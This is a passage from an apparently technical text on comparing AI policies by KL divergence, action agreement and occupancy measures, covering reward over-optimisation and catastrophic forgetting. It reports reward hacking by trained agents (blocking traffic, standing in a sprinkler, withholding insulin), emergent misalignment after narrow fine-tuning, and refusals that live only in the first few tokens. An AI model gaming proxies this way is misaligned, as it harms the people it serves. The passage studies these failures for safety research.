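Trhlik and colleagues describe utilities as "context-conditioned measurements", which suggests that an auditor could fit a separate utility function for each context. But the main reason to measure an objective is to predict choices that nobody has observed yet. The more contexts require their own utility function, the closer the collection comes to a record of the model's policy, meaning what it does in each situation.

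## Distances between policies: KL divergence and action agreement

An evaluator can compare two policies directly by giving both the same prompts and measuring how differently they respond. This avoids the ambiguity of inferring a reward to explain each policy, but it does not measure whether a difference is good or bad.

### Two directions of KL divergence

Let π₀ be a language model before some stage of training and π the same model afterwards. For a prompt x, three common distances between them are

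$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)},\qquad \mathrm{TV}=\frac12\sum_y\big|\pi(y\mid x)-\pi_0(y\mid x)\big|$$

KL(new‖old) averages over answers from the new model, and KL(old‖new) averages over answers from the old one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls the divergence "reverse" KL when the samples come from the policy in training and "forward" KL when they come from the fixed distribution. Total variation (TV) is the same in both directions and ranges from 0 to 1.

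Suppose the old model gives two answers equally often and a third answer once in a million times. Training could change it in several ways:

| Change in the new model | KL(new‖old) | KL(old‖new) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives one of the two usual answers only 1 time in 100 | 0.64 | 1.61 | 0.49 |
| Gives it only 1 time in 10,000 | 0.69 | 3.91 | 0.50 |
| Gives the third answer 1 time in 10 | 1.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

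KL(new‖old) is large when the new model does things the old one hardly ever did, so it is the better choice for an evaluator worried about new kinds of misbehaviour. KL(old‖new) is better for one worried about lost abilities, because it is large when the new model has stopped doing things the old one did often.

KL divergence can also be large when total variation is tiny. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ran an automated search for token sequences that a reward model scores highly. The highest-scoring sequence they found had a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰ under the chat version of Llama 2. A policy that outputs this sequence 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise behaves like Llama, has a KL divergence of 13 nats from Llama, although the total variation is only 0.01.

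### Estimating it on a language model

Nobody can sum over all possible answers, but the definition of KL divergence as an average makes it easy to estimate from samples. As in Hamidieh and colleagues' calculation of implicit rewards, the log-ratio for a whole answer is the sum of the log-ratios at each token:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

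An evaluator samples answers from π and averages this sum over answers and prompts. A token with a probability of 0.6 under the new model and 0.3 under the old adds 0.69 to the sum, while one with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 subtracts 0.69. The sum for a single answer can therefore be negative, although the true average never is. Comparing all the next-token probabilities at each position, instead of only those of the sampled token, gives a less noisy estimate. Kwa and colleagues define KL divergence this way, averaging over the situations that the new policy reaches.

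Both methods require token probabilities from both models, and in practice the models must also divide text into the same tokens. An outsider who receives only text can't use either method, but a developer can easily do so when comparing two versions of its own model.

The KL divergence between two models' answers grows with answer length. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) covers 48 ways of fine-tuning a model, most of which moved it by 0.02 to 0.3 nats per token, or 10 to 150 nats over a 500-token answer. A KL divergence of 10 nats could therefore mean a slight change to long answers or a drastic change to short ones. Dividing by length makes long and short answers comparable, but it dilutes any change that affects only a few tokens. With total variation, small differences accumulate over a long answer until the two models' answers are almost completely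 distinguishable. The measure then stays close to 1 even if the models diverge further.

### Picking the best of n answers

Best-of-n sampling, where a reward model picks one of n answers from π₀, is a useful exception, because an evaluator can put a limit on its KL divergence without seeing any probabilities. Suppose that no two answers tie and that each is so rare that the same one almost never comes up twice. Let u be the share of π₀'s answers that score below the chosen one. The highest of n draws has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, whereas a single draw has a density of 1, so

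$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.91 nats for n = 1,000. KL divergence grows slowly with n because each additional nat requires almost three times as many samples.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had used as if it were exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, with a reward for answering 1. However large n is, the KL divergence can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, which is its value when the policy always answers 1. The formula gives 1.84 at n = 16 and keeps rising as n grows.

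The formula is close to exact when n²δ is much smaller than 1, where δ is the highest probability of any single answer. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ. If no answer has a probability above one in 100,000, the error at n = 16 is at most 0.005 nats. At n = 1,000 the bound rises to 20 nats, which is too loose to be useful, and guaranteeing an error below 0.1 nats would require δ below about one in 20 million. Essays easily meet that condition, but yes-or-no questions and short tool calls do not.

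### Distance from which model?

Nearly all published KL figures measure distance from an earlier version of the model, which may have been harmful itself. If the earlier version, π₀, complies with 40 per cent of dangerous requests, an exact copy has a KL divergence of zero from it and complies just as often. Training π₀ to refuse all of them produces a divergence of at least −ln 0.6, or 0.51 nats. Raising its compliance to 88 per cent could produce the same divergence.

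Whether a large distance is desirable therefore depends on the reference model. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a safety training method and presents a high KL divergence between the trained model and its base model on safety prompts as a success. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, start from a model they presume is already aligned and try to keep the distance from it small.

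### Over-optimisation curves

KL divergence from the starting model also serves as a measure of optimisation pressure. The best-known results come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people's true preferences and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and tracked the score from the large one. With d as the square root of KL(π‖π₀), the gain in this "true" reward followed

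$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The fitted constants α and β differ between the two methods and vary with the size of the proxy reward model and its training data. Both curves rise, peak and then fall as the policy increasingly exploits errors in the proxy. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). Reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gain of β exp(α/β − 1). The gain returns to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

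In practice, best-of-n rarely gets that far. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gain would peak at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples, and disappear at 25 nats, or about 200 billion samples.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and tested it successfully up to n = 60,000, where the KL divergence is 10 nats. The performance of policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. KL divergence therefore seems a good guide to when to stop optimizing, for a fixed method and reward model.

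KL divergence does not work for comparing optimization methods. Reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n, both to improve the true reward and to reduce it. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had about the same effect on the true reward as stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the curves to methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. It uses win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true reward. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a peak in the curve but do not determine its exact shape.

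Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model in which the true rewards of answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a policy stays within K nats of a reference that knows nothing about the rewards, and learns about them only from M comparisons, its average gain is at most

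$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The part that depends on K is fairly tight. At the KL divergences of best-of-16 and best-of-1,000, it allows gains of 1.92σ and 3.44σ, while the best of 16 and of 1,000 normal draws are on average 1.77σ and 3.24σ above the mean.

The part that depends on M limits how much optimisation is worthwhile. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows with the logarithm of pM. Doubling the preference data therefore raises the budget by only about 0.7 nats, and multiplying it by 500 raises the budget by about 6.

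To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward on each curve grew with the square root of ln M, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.97 to 0.99 for clean labels and about 0.95 to 0.96 for noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, ln M without the square root fit about as well.

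This work explains the square-root rise that Gao and colleagues found and adds the missing dependence on data. But Aouad and colleagues optimised by selecting and reweighting sampled answers, not by training a policy, and normally distributed rewards leave out disasters of the kind in the three-action world. (Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL limit can fail completely if enormous errors in the proxy are not rare enough.)

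### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

Over-optimisation curves describe performance on the task being trained. Training can also damage abilities it was not meant to affect, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or tool use. Some copies learned by supervised fine-tuning, which imitates given answers, and others by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When both methods reached the same performance on the new task, the supervised copies had lost more performance on six older benchmarks.

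The amount of forgetting followed KL(π₀‖π), which Shenfeld and colleagues measured only on prompts from the new task. This is convenient because nobody can list everything a model could previously do. A quadratic function of KL(π₀‖π) explained 71 per cent of the variance in forgetting among the language models. In a small image-classification experiment, it explained 96 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for KL(π‖π₀), 80 per cent for total variation and at most 58 per cent for measures of change in the network's weights or internal activity. It makes sense that KL(π₀‖π) predicts forgetting best, because it is the direction that grows when a model stops doing what it used to do. The 96 per cent figure comes from a three-layer network that classifies pictures of digits and clothes, although the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* quotes it as a general result about fine-tuning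 methods.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether the distance affected forgetting, or only the choice of algorithm did. For the digit task, they calculated which labels would give perfect accuracy with the smallest KL divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

The same calculation helps explain why reinforcement learning usually stays closer to the old model. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the nearest perfect policy keeps the old model's correct answers in their old proportions and drops the rest. Its KL(π‖π₀) is −ln p, where p is how often the old model was correct. If the old model was correct a quarter of the time, that is 1.39 nats, whereas a policy that always gives one correct answer that the old model gave 1 per cent of the time is 4.6 nats away. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under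 certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the nearest perfect policy that the model can represent.

Other researchers have found clearer support for the contrast between training methods than for the law itself. *GFT* (2026) also reports the largest KL divergence and the most forgetting for supervised fine-tuning. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting across all models, methods and datasets is 0.52, so KL divergence accounts for 27 per cent of the variance in forgetting. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) finds that forgetting rises with KL divergence for models trained by evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights, but not for models trained with GRPO. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation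 is moderately positive on one dataset and often negative on another, though each figure is based on only six models.

The 48 fine-tuning settings in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* may reconcile these results. The models' helpfulness collapsed when KL divergence exceeded about 0.3 nats per token. Below that, models with different earlier training kept different amounts of reward at the same KL divergence. So a very large distance is a reliable warning, but within the usual range, what changed and how robust the original model was matter more than the distance.

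### Safety training in the first few tokens

For some purposes, where two policies differ within an answer matters more than how much they differ in total. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) measured the KL divergence between safety-trained models and their base models at each token position on harmful requests. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Those tokens largely determine whether a model refuses, since even a base model tends to continue a refusal once one has begun. The small divergence at later positions means that safety training has barely changed how the model continues an answer that doesn't begin with a refusal.

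A per-token average would hide this pattern. If safety training adds 5 nats over the opening tokens and nothing afterwards, the average is 0.5 nats per token for a ten-token answer but only 0.01 for a 500-token answer, which is below the usual range for fine-tuning. Later training that removed the refusals could produce an equally small average. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful examples also changed the first tokens most.

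*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow in this sense. Newer methods, including the one in *ShallowDefend*, train a model to reason about a request before answering. For *SAVeR²*, the KL divergence from the base model stays high throughout the answer on safety prompts and low on general ones. For *ShallowDefend*, the divergence between the aligned and unaligned versions of the model spreads over the model's assessment of the request, peaks near the decision and then fades.

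Both versions in *ShallowDefend* also differ greatly from the base model, starting at the first token, because they assess a request before answering and the base model does not. An evaluator who measured only the distance from the base model would therefore get a large value for both the aligned and the unaligned version.

### Narrow fine-tuning that causes broad misbehaviour

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad answers in one narrow area, such as code with hidden security flaws, also misbehaves on unrelated questions. Kaczér and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty prevents this. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on subtly harmful answers in four areas, with and without the penalty. Another language model judged the fine-tuned models' answers to general questions and to questions from the training area.

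| Training data | Misaligned on general questions, no penalty | Same, with KL penalty | Misaligned in the area of training, no penalty | Same, with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

Although each case was run only once, the penalty removed more than 90 per cent of the broad misbehaviour in all of them, so limiting KL divergence can prevent harm.

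However, the penalty also blocked harmless learning. In one test, the model had to simplify algebra with the meanings of the operators swapped, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38 per cent accuracy. With the penalty, the model scored 0 to 1 per cent, the same as without training. Kaczér and colleagues describe the penalty as "agnostic to the type of behavior change". The penalty did no damage when the model learned to answer questions in Faroese, so they leave open how often the problem would arise in practice.

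A more selective method worked better. When Kaczér and colleagues mixed in 5 per cent of carefully chosen examples of good behaviour, misaligned answers after the legal training fell to 0.8 per cent, and the model could still learn the swapped algebra. The method therefore reduced the harm while letting the model change in other ways, and a model that has moved far from its original policy may only have learned something new.

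One alternative is to use the log-ratio to measure whether fine-tuning moved a policy towards misaligned answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) takes pairs of aligned and misaligned answers and measures how much fine-tuning raised the likelihood of the misaligned answer relative to the aligned one. This is the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards, up to scale. For models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, the shift was positive on nine of ten validation pairs. But the average shifts were almost identical, at 0.290, 0.296 and 0.290, while the models gave misaligned answers 27, 35 and 27 per cent of the time. The measure detected misalignment in all three models but gave little indication of which was worst. It also requires writing or collecting misaligned answers first.

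Researchers would check any distance between policies against rates of misbehaviour, but those rates are themselves uncertain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the apparent ease of reversing emergent misalignment depended largely on the lengths of the training answers. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in what they did wrong. A single KL divergence is unlikely to distinguish such models either, because it does not even separate good changes from bad ones.

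### Action agreement

When a provider hides its model's probabilities, or when the reference is a person, an evaluator can still count how often the two make the same choice. Over a set of situations D, action agreement is

$$\mathrm{Agr}(\pi,h)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\;\Pr\big[a_\pi(s)=a_h(s)\big]$$

where a_π(s) is the model's action in situation s and a_h(s) is the person's. Free text must first become actions, such as approving or refusing a refund. Two refusals then count as the same action however differently they read, so changes in style don't affect the result, as they do with KL divergence. The reference can also be someone whose judgement the evaluator trusts, not just the previous version of the model.

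(An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities can get part of the way to a KL divergence from people. A model's average loss on answers that people wrote equals KL(h‖π) plus a constant that depends only on the people. The constant is unknown, but it cancels when the evaluator compares two models on the same answers. This shows which model writes more like those people, wording included.)

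Two identical policies can agree less than 100 per cent of the time if their choices are probabilistic. If each approves a certain refund 90 per cent of the time, they will make the same choice in only 82 per cent of independent trials. Evaluators can account for this by comparing each policy's most likely action, or by measuring how often the reference policy agrees with itself.

People's inconsistency also limits how often a model can agree with them. In Aouad and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels, simulated annotators were more likely to make mistakes when two answers were close in quality, and 33.6 per cent of their choices differed from the true ranking. A model that always chose the better answer would agree with such an annotator only 66.4 per cent of the time, and no model could agree more often. Two such annotators would agree with each other between 55 and 66 per cent of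 the time, depending on how the mistakes are distributed. A model's raw agreement rate therefore means little without the rate at which two people agree with each other.

A more serious problem for safety is that the average counts every choice equally. Suppose an office agent makes 1,000 decisions. In 990 of them, such as which folder to use, a wrong choice does 1 unit of harm. In the other ten, such as whether to delete the only backup, it does 10,000 units. One model chooses differently from a careful person on 50 routine decisions and no serious ones. Another does so only on the ten serious decisions.

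| Model | Agreement | Total cost | Agreement weighted by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differs on 50 routine decisions | 95% | 50 | 99.95% |
| Differs on 10 grave decisions | 99% | 100,000 | 1% |

The second model has the higher agreement and does 2,000 times as much damage. Weighting each decision by the harm a mistake would cause ranks the models correctly, but the evaluator has to know how large those harms are. An evaluator who knew the exact harm from every possible mistake could calculate regret directly and would not need to measure agreement.

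A rougher method is to report agreement on grave decisions separately, which also makes better use of a limited sample. If a model gets one in ten grave decisions wrong, a random sample of 500 decisions from this agent's work has a 61 per cent chance of containing no grave mistakes. A sample of 500 grave decisions would contain about 50 mistakes. But to collect that sample, the evaluator has to know in advance which kinds of decision are grave.

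## How small differences in action become large differences in outcome

Action agreement scores each decision separately, even when it weights some more than others. But an early choice also affects which situations come later, so over a long run, a policy that rarely departs from its reference can spend most of its time in situations the reference never reaches. Even in a single step, a policy can be close to its reference and still cause great harm if a very rare action has an extreme result.

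### Mistakes that accumulate

If a model imitating an expert chooses a different action in one situation out of a thousand, the chance of at least one deviation over 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. How much a deviation worsens the outcome depends on whether the model can get back to where the expert would have been.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the cost, which Ross and Bagnell had proved in an earlier paper. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost of a run of T steps. Let ε be the share of situations on the expert's own runs in which the model π chooses differently from the expert π*. Then

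$$J(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

To see why, imagine that the model and the expert start the same run with the same luck. Until the model first deviates, both are in the same situations and incur the same costs. If the error rate at step t is ε_t, the chance that the model first deviates at that step is at most ε_t. The chance that it has deviated by any given step is therefore at most ε₁ + … + ε_T, which equals Tε. After deviating, the model's cost per step is at most 1 higher than the expert's. Each step thus adds at most Tε to the expected cost, and T steps add at most T²ε.

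*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) adds that the extra cost cannot exceed T, and attributes the square to the learner's inability to recover after a mistake. The table shows how much this matters when ε is 0.001 and the expert's cost is zero.

| Steps | Chance of at least one deviation | Expected cost if each mistake costs 1 and is then undone | Expected cost if the first mistake is permanent | Limit T²ε |
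|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

In every row, the model agrees with the expert in 99.9 per cent of the expert's situations. When mistakes are permanent, lengthening the run tenfold, from 100 steps to 1,000, increases the total loss 75-fold.

Ross and Bagnell's limit is tight because total loss does grow with the square of T in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. In training, the program always receives the correct previous item and has an error rate of ε. In use, it receives its own previous prediction, so one mistake leads to others. With ε at 0.001 and 1,000 items, the formula for this example gives 284 expected mistakes, compared with 1 if the program always received the correct previous item.

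A better limit applies if the evaluator measures ε in the situations the model itself reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most uTε. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. For example, u is small if the worst mistake the model can make is a bad edit to a file under version control, but large if it can delete a backup.

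So an evaluator should let the agent run, then ask the expert what they would have done in the situations it reached. This reveals a model that makes one slip and then behaves erratically because everything is unfamiliar, but not one that makes an irreversible slip and then behaves sensibly, because its agreement with the expert stays high despite the damage. Consulting the expert has limits in training too, since *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that algorithms that do so along the way cannot beat plain imitation in the worst case.

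### Rare answers with extreme scores

The second problem can arise in a single step. Kwa and colleagues study heavy-tailed proxy rewards, meaning the chance of a score above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. They prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, there is another distribution whose average is as high as you like and whose KL divergence from the first is as small as you like.

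Their proof constructs it. Pick a high threshold t, raise the total probability of scores above t to c/t, and scale down everything else slightly to compensate. The favoured answers all score more than t, so the average rises by at least about c. The price is

$$\mathrm{KL}\;\approx\;\frac{c}{t}\left(\ln\frac{c/t}{\Pr(\text{score}>t)}-1\right)$$

For a heavy-tailed distribution, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the expression shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. The example uses c = 10 and a distribution where the chance of a score above t is 1/t². The last column gives the expression's value for the same construction when that chance is e⁻ᵗ, which is light-tailed.

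| Threshold t | Answers above t before | Answers above t after | KL in nats | KL in nats for the light tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10 |

In the last row, a policy adds at least 10 to its average score using about 0.00015 nats. The true increase is about 20, because scores above t average 2t when the tail is 1/t². With the light tail, adding 10 to the average takes at least 7.6 nats.

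Kwa and colleagues show that the result also holds for a language model that writes one token at a time, if the score depends only on the finished text. If the true reward is light-tailed and only the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy very close to the reference must have nearly the same true reward as the reference, although its proxy reward may be enormous. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

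In this case, the catastrophe is only that optimisation achieves nothing. But the same theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, including damage. If the damage done by the reference policy's answers is heavy-tailed, some policy with very small KL divergence from the reference policy does arbitrarily large damage on average. Policy Q in the three-action world is a small example. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and whether training finds them depends on the algorithm.

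When the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the news is much better. If the true reward has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises it without limit too. Independence is a strong assumption, however, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. They give an example in which the true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for those with a true reward between −1 and 1. The highest proxy scores then nearly all belong to mediocre answers with lucky errors, so selecting harder and harder on the proxy never brings the average true reward above 1. (They give the limit as 0, but it is 1, since among the mediocre answers the better ones still have an advantage.)

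To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model with the larger one. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for the larger model's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring sequences was also reassuring, because a policy that produces the best sequence found 1 per cent of the time has a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original policy but raises the average score by only about 0.02.

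This is decent evidence about two small reward models, but the search could cover only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. Gao and colleagues' over-optimisation curves also need an explanation, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the cause is dependence between the errors and the true reward.

Agents may be more exposed to heavy tails than chatbots, because their rewards can come directly from the world. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent rewarded by profit, since financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed. A developer could make the reward light-tailed by capping it, but the agent would then have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

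### Comparing where policies go

An evaluator can also compare two policies by their occupancy measures, the discounted frequencies that helped to explain STARC distances. For a situation s and an action a, the frequency is

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}\big[s_t=s,\;a_t=a\big]$$

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1, so weighting each reward by its frequency gives the policy's average reward per step. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, two policies' averages differ by at most the total variation between their occupancy measures, however long the run is. Comparing occupancy measures therefore already accounts for accumulation.

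Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this to connect a distance between objectives to a limit on harm. They start with how designers choose proxies. For example, the designer of a simulated motorway junction might reward a few self-driving cars for the average speed of all traffic. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journeys, so the proxy looks sensible. But a policy trained on it learns to block the slip road, so that motorway traffic flows freely while the cars on the slip road wait indefinitely.

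Their definition captures what was reasonable about the proxy. A proxy reward R_P is correlated with the true reward R if, over the situations and actions that a reference policy π₀ produces,

$$\rho=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_0}}\!\left[\frac{R_P-J_P(\pi_0)}{\sigma_P}\cdot\frac{R-J(\pi_0)}{\sigma}\right]>0$$

Here J and J_P are the average true and proxy rewards per step, and σ and σ_P are the standard deviations of the two rewards under π₀. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than π₀. The correlation ρ is the same as in the Pearson distance, with the occupancy measure of the reference policy π₀ as the coverage distribution. It does not restrict how the proxy scores situations that π₀ never reaches.

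To limit the harm from those situations, Laidlaw and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence, which adds up squared differences in probability, each divided by the original probability:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_0})=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)}$$

They prove that for any policy π that goes only where π₀ sometimes goes,

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{\sigma}\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\left(\frac{J_P(\pi)-J_P(\pi_0)}{\sigma_P}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_0})}\right)$$

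The proof first shifts and rescales both rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under π₀. The difference between the proxy and ρ times the true reward then has a variance of 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the occupancy measure can move the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under π₀ times the square root of χ². The average difference can therefore grow by at most the square-root term, and rearranging this inequality gives the bound.

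Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations. If χ² is 1, the true reward must have risen by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, it could have fallen by as much as 0.375 standard deviations. The guarantee weakens quickly as the correlation falls. The proxy's gain, in standard deviations, can never exceed the square root of χ², and at a correlation of 0.3 the theorem guarantees an improvement in the true reward only if the proxy's gain is at least 95 per cent of that maximum.

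A developer can still use the right-hand side as a training objective. It is zero for the reference policy, so any policy that scores above zero must improve the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct environments where no policy scores above zero, even though some policies would improve both rewards, so a cautious developer may get no improvement.

### Why action-level distances give no such limit

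Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost none of the possible penalties on differences between action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward. The result covers every f-divergence, including KL, chi-squared and total variation, and any increasing function of that divergence's average over the steps of a run.

Their counterexample has a good situation, a bad one, and two others included only to give the proxy the required correlation. The agent nearly always starts in the good situation and can move to the bad one, from which it never returns. The true reward is +1 in the good situation and −1 in the bad one, and the proxy reverses these values. With γ at 0.99, the reference policy has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the good situation at each step, so it spends half its discounted time in each. Another policy has a 2 per cent chance of leaving and spends only a third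 of its discounted time in the good situation. The average true reward over these two situations is 0 for the reference policy and −0.33 for the other, though the KL divergence between their choices in the good situation is 0.004 nats.

If γ is instead 0.999 and the two probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, the harm stays the same but the KL divergence falls to 0.0004 nats. So whatever penalty strength a developer fixes in advance, there can be an environment with runs long enough to make the penalty negligible.

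In the theorem, the environment is chosen after the penalty, but a developer who knows the environment in advance could use a heavier penalty. The chain rule for KL divergence implies that the divergence between two occupancy measures is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the discounted average divergence between the policies' actions, or 100 times when γ is 0.99. An action-level distance can therefore understate the difference in where policies go by a factor of up to about the effective length of a run. Multiplying the distance by that length would be safe, but it would also penalise every harmless difference as if it accumulated.

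### Chi-squared against KL

The choice between chi-squared and KL divergence is separate from the choice between occupancy measures and actions. In the three-action world, where a run has only one step, the two kinds of distance are the same, so only the formula matters:

| Policy | KL in nats | χ² | Largest possible loss, σ√χ² | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, usually mediocre | 1.76 | 7.1 | 2.7 | 0.16 |
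| Q, disaster one time in a thousand | 0.006 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Disaster 16 per cent of the time | 1.76 | about 25,000 | about 160 | 159 |

Like KL, chi-squared wrongly places P further from the reference than Q. But P is only seven times as far away as Q, compared with 300 times under KL. Chi-squared also separates P from the third policy, which has the same KL divergence as P but does a thousand times as much damage. It does so because it depends on the ratio of the probabilities rather than its logarithm.

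It also gives a limit on the loss, and for Q that limit is almost exact. But to compute it, an evaluator needs σ, the standard deviation of the true reward under the reference policy. Nearly all of σ in this example comes from a one-in-a-million disaster, which a sample of ordinary size would miss.

Kwa and colleagues point out that KL's weakness with heavy tails remains when it is applied to occupancy measures. Chi-squared does better on their construction. With a tail of 1/t², chi-squared stays at about 100 however high the threshold, while KL falls toward zero as the threshold rises. But chi-squared also fails if the tail is heavy enough. With a tail of 1/t^1.5, the variance is infinite, Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem no longer applies, and chi-squared for the same construction also falls toward zero.

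### Insulin, traffic and tomatoes

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. In one, a policy gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the patients' health, while the proxy gives the most weight to the cost of insulin. If a policy gives slightly less insulin at each step, its actions stay close to the reference policy's, but the patients' glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

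The other proxies were average speed in the traffic simulation, a pandemic score that left out the political cost of lockdowns, and a score for a tomato-watering robot that also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The fifth environment was a chatbot, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands for glucose and traffic.

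| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Action KL | Action χ² | Occupancy KL | Occupancy χ² | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
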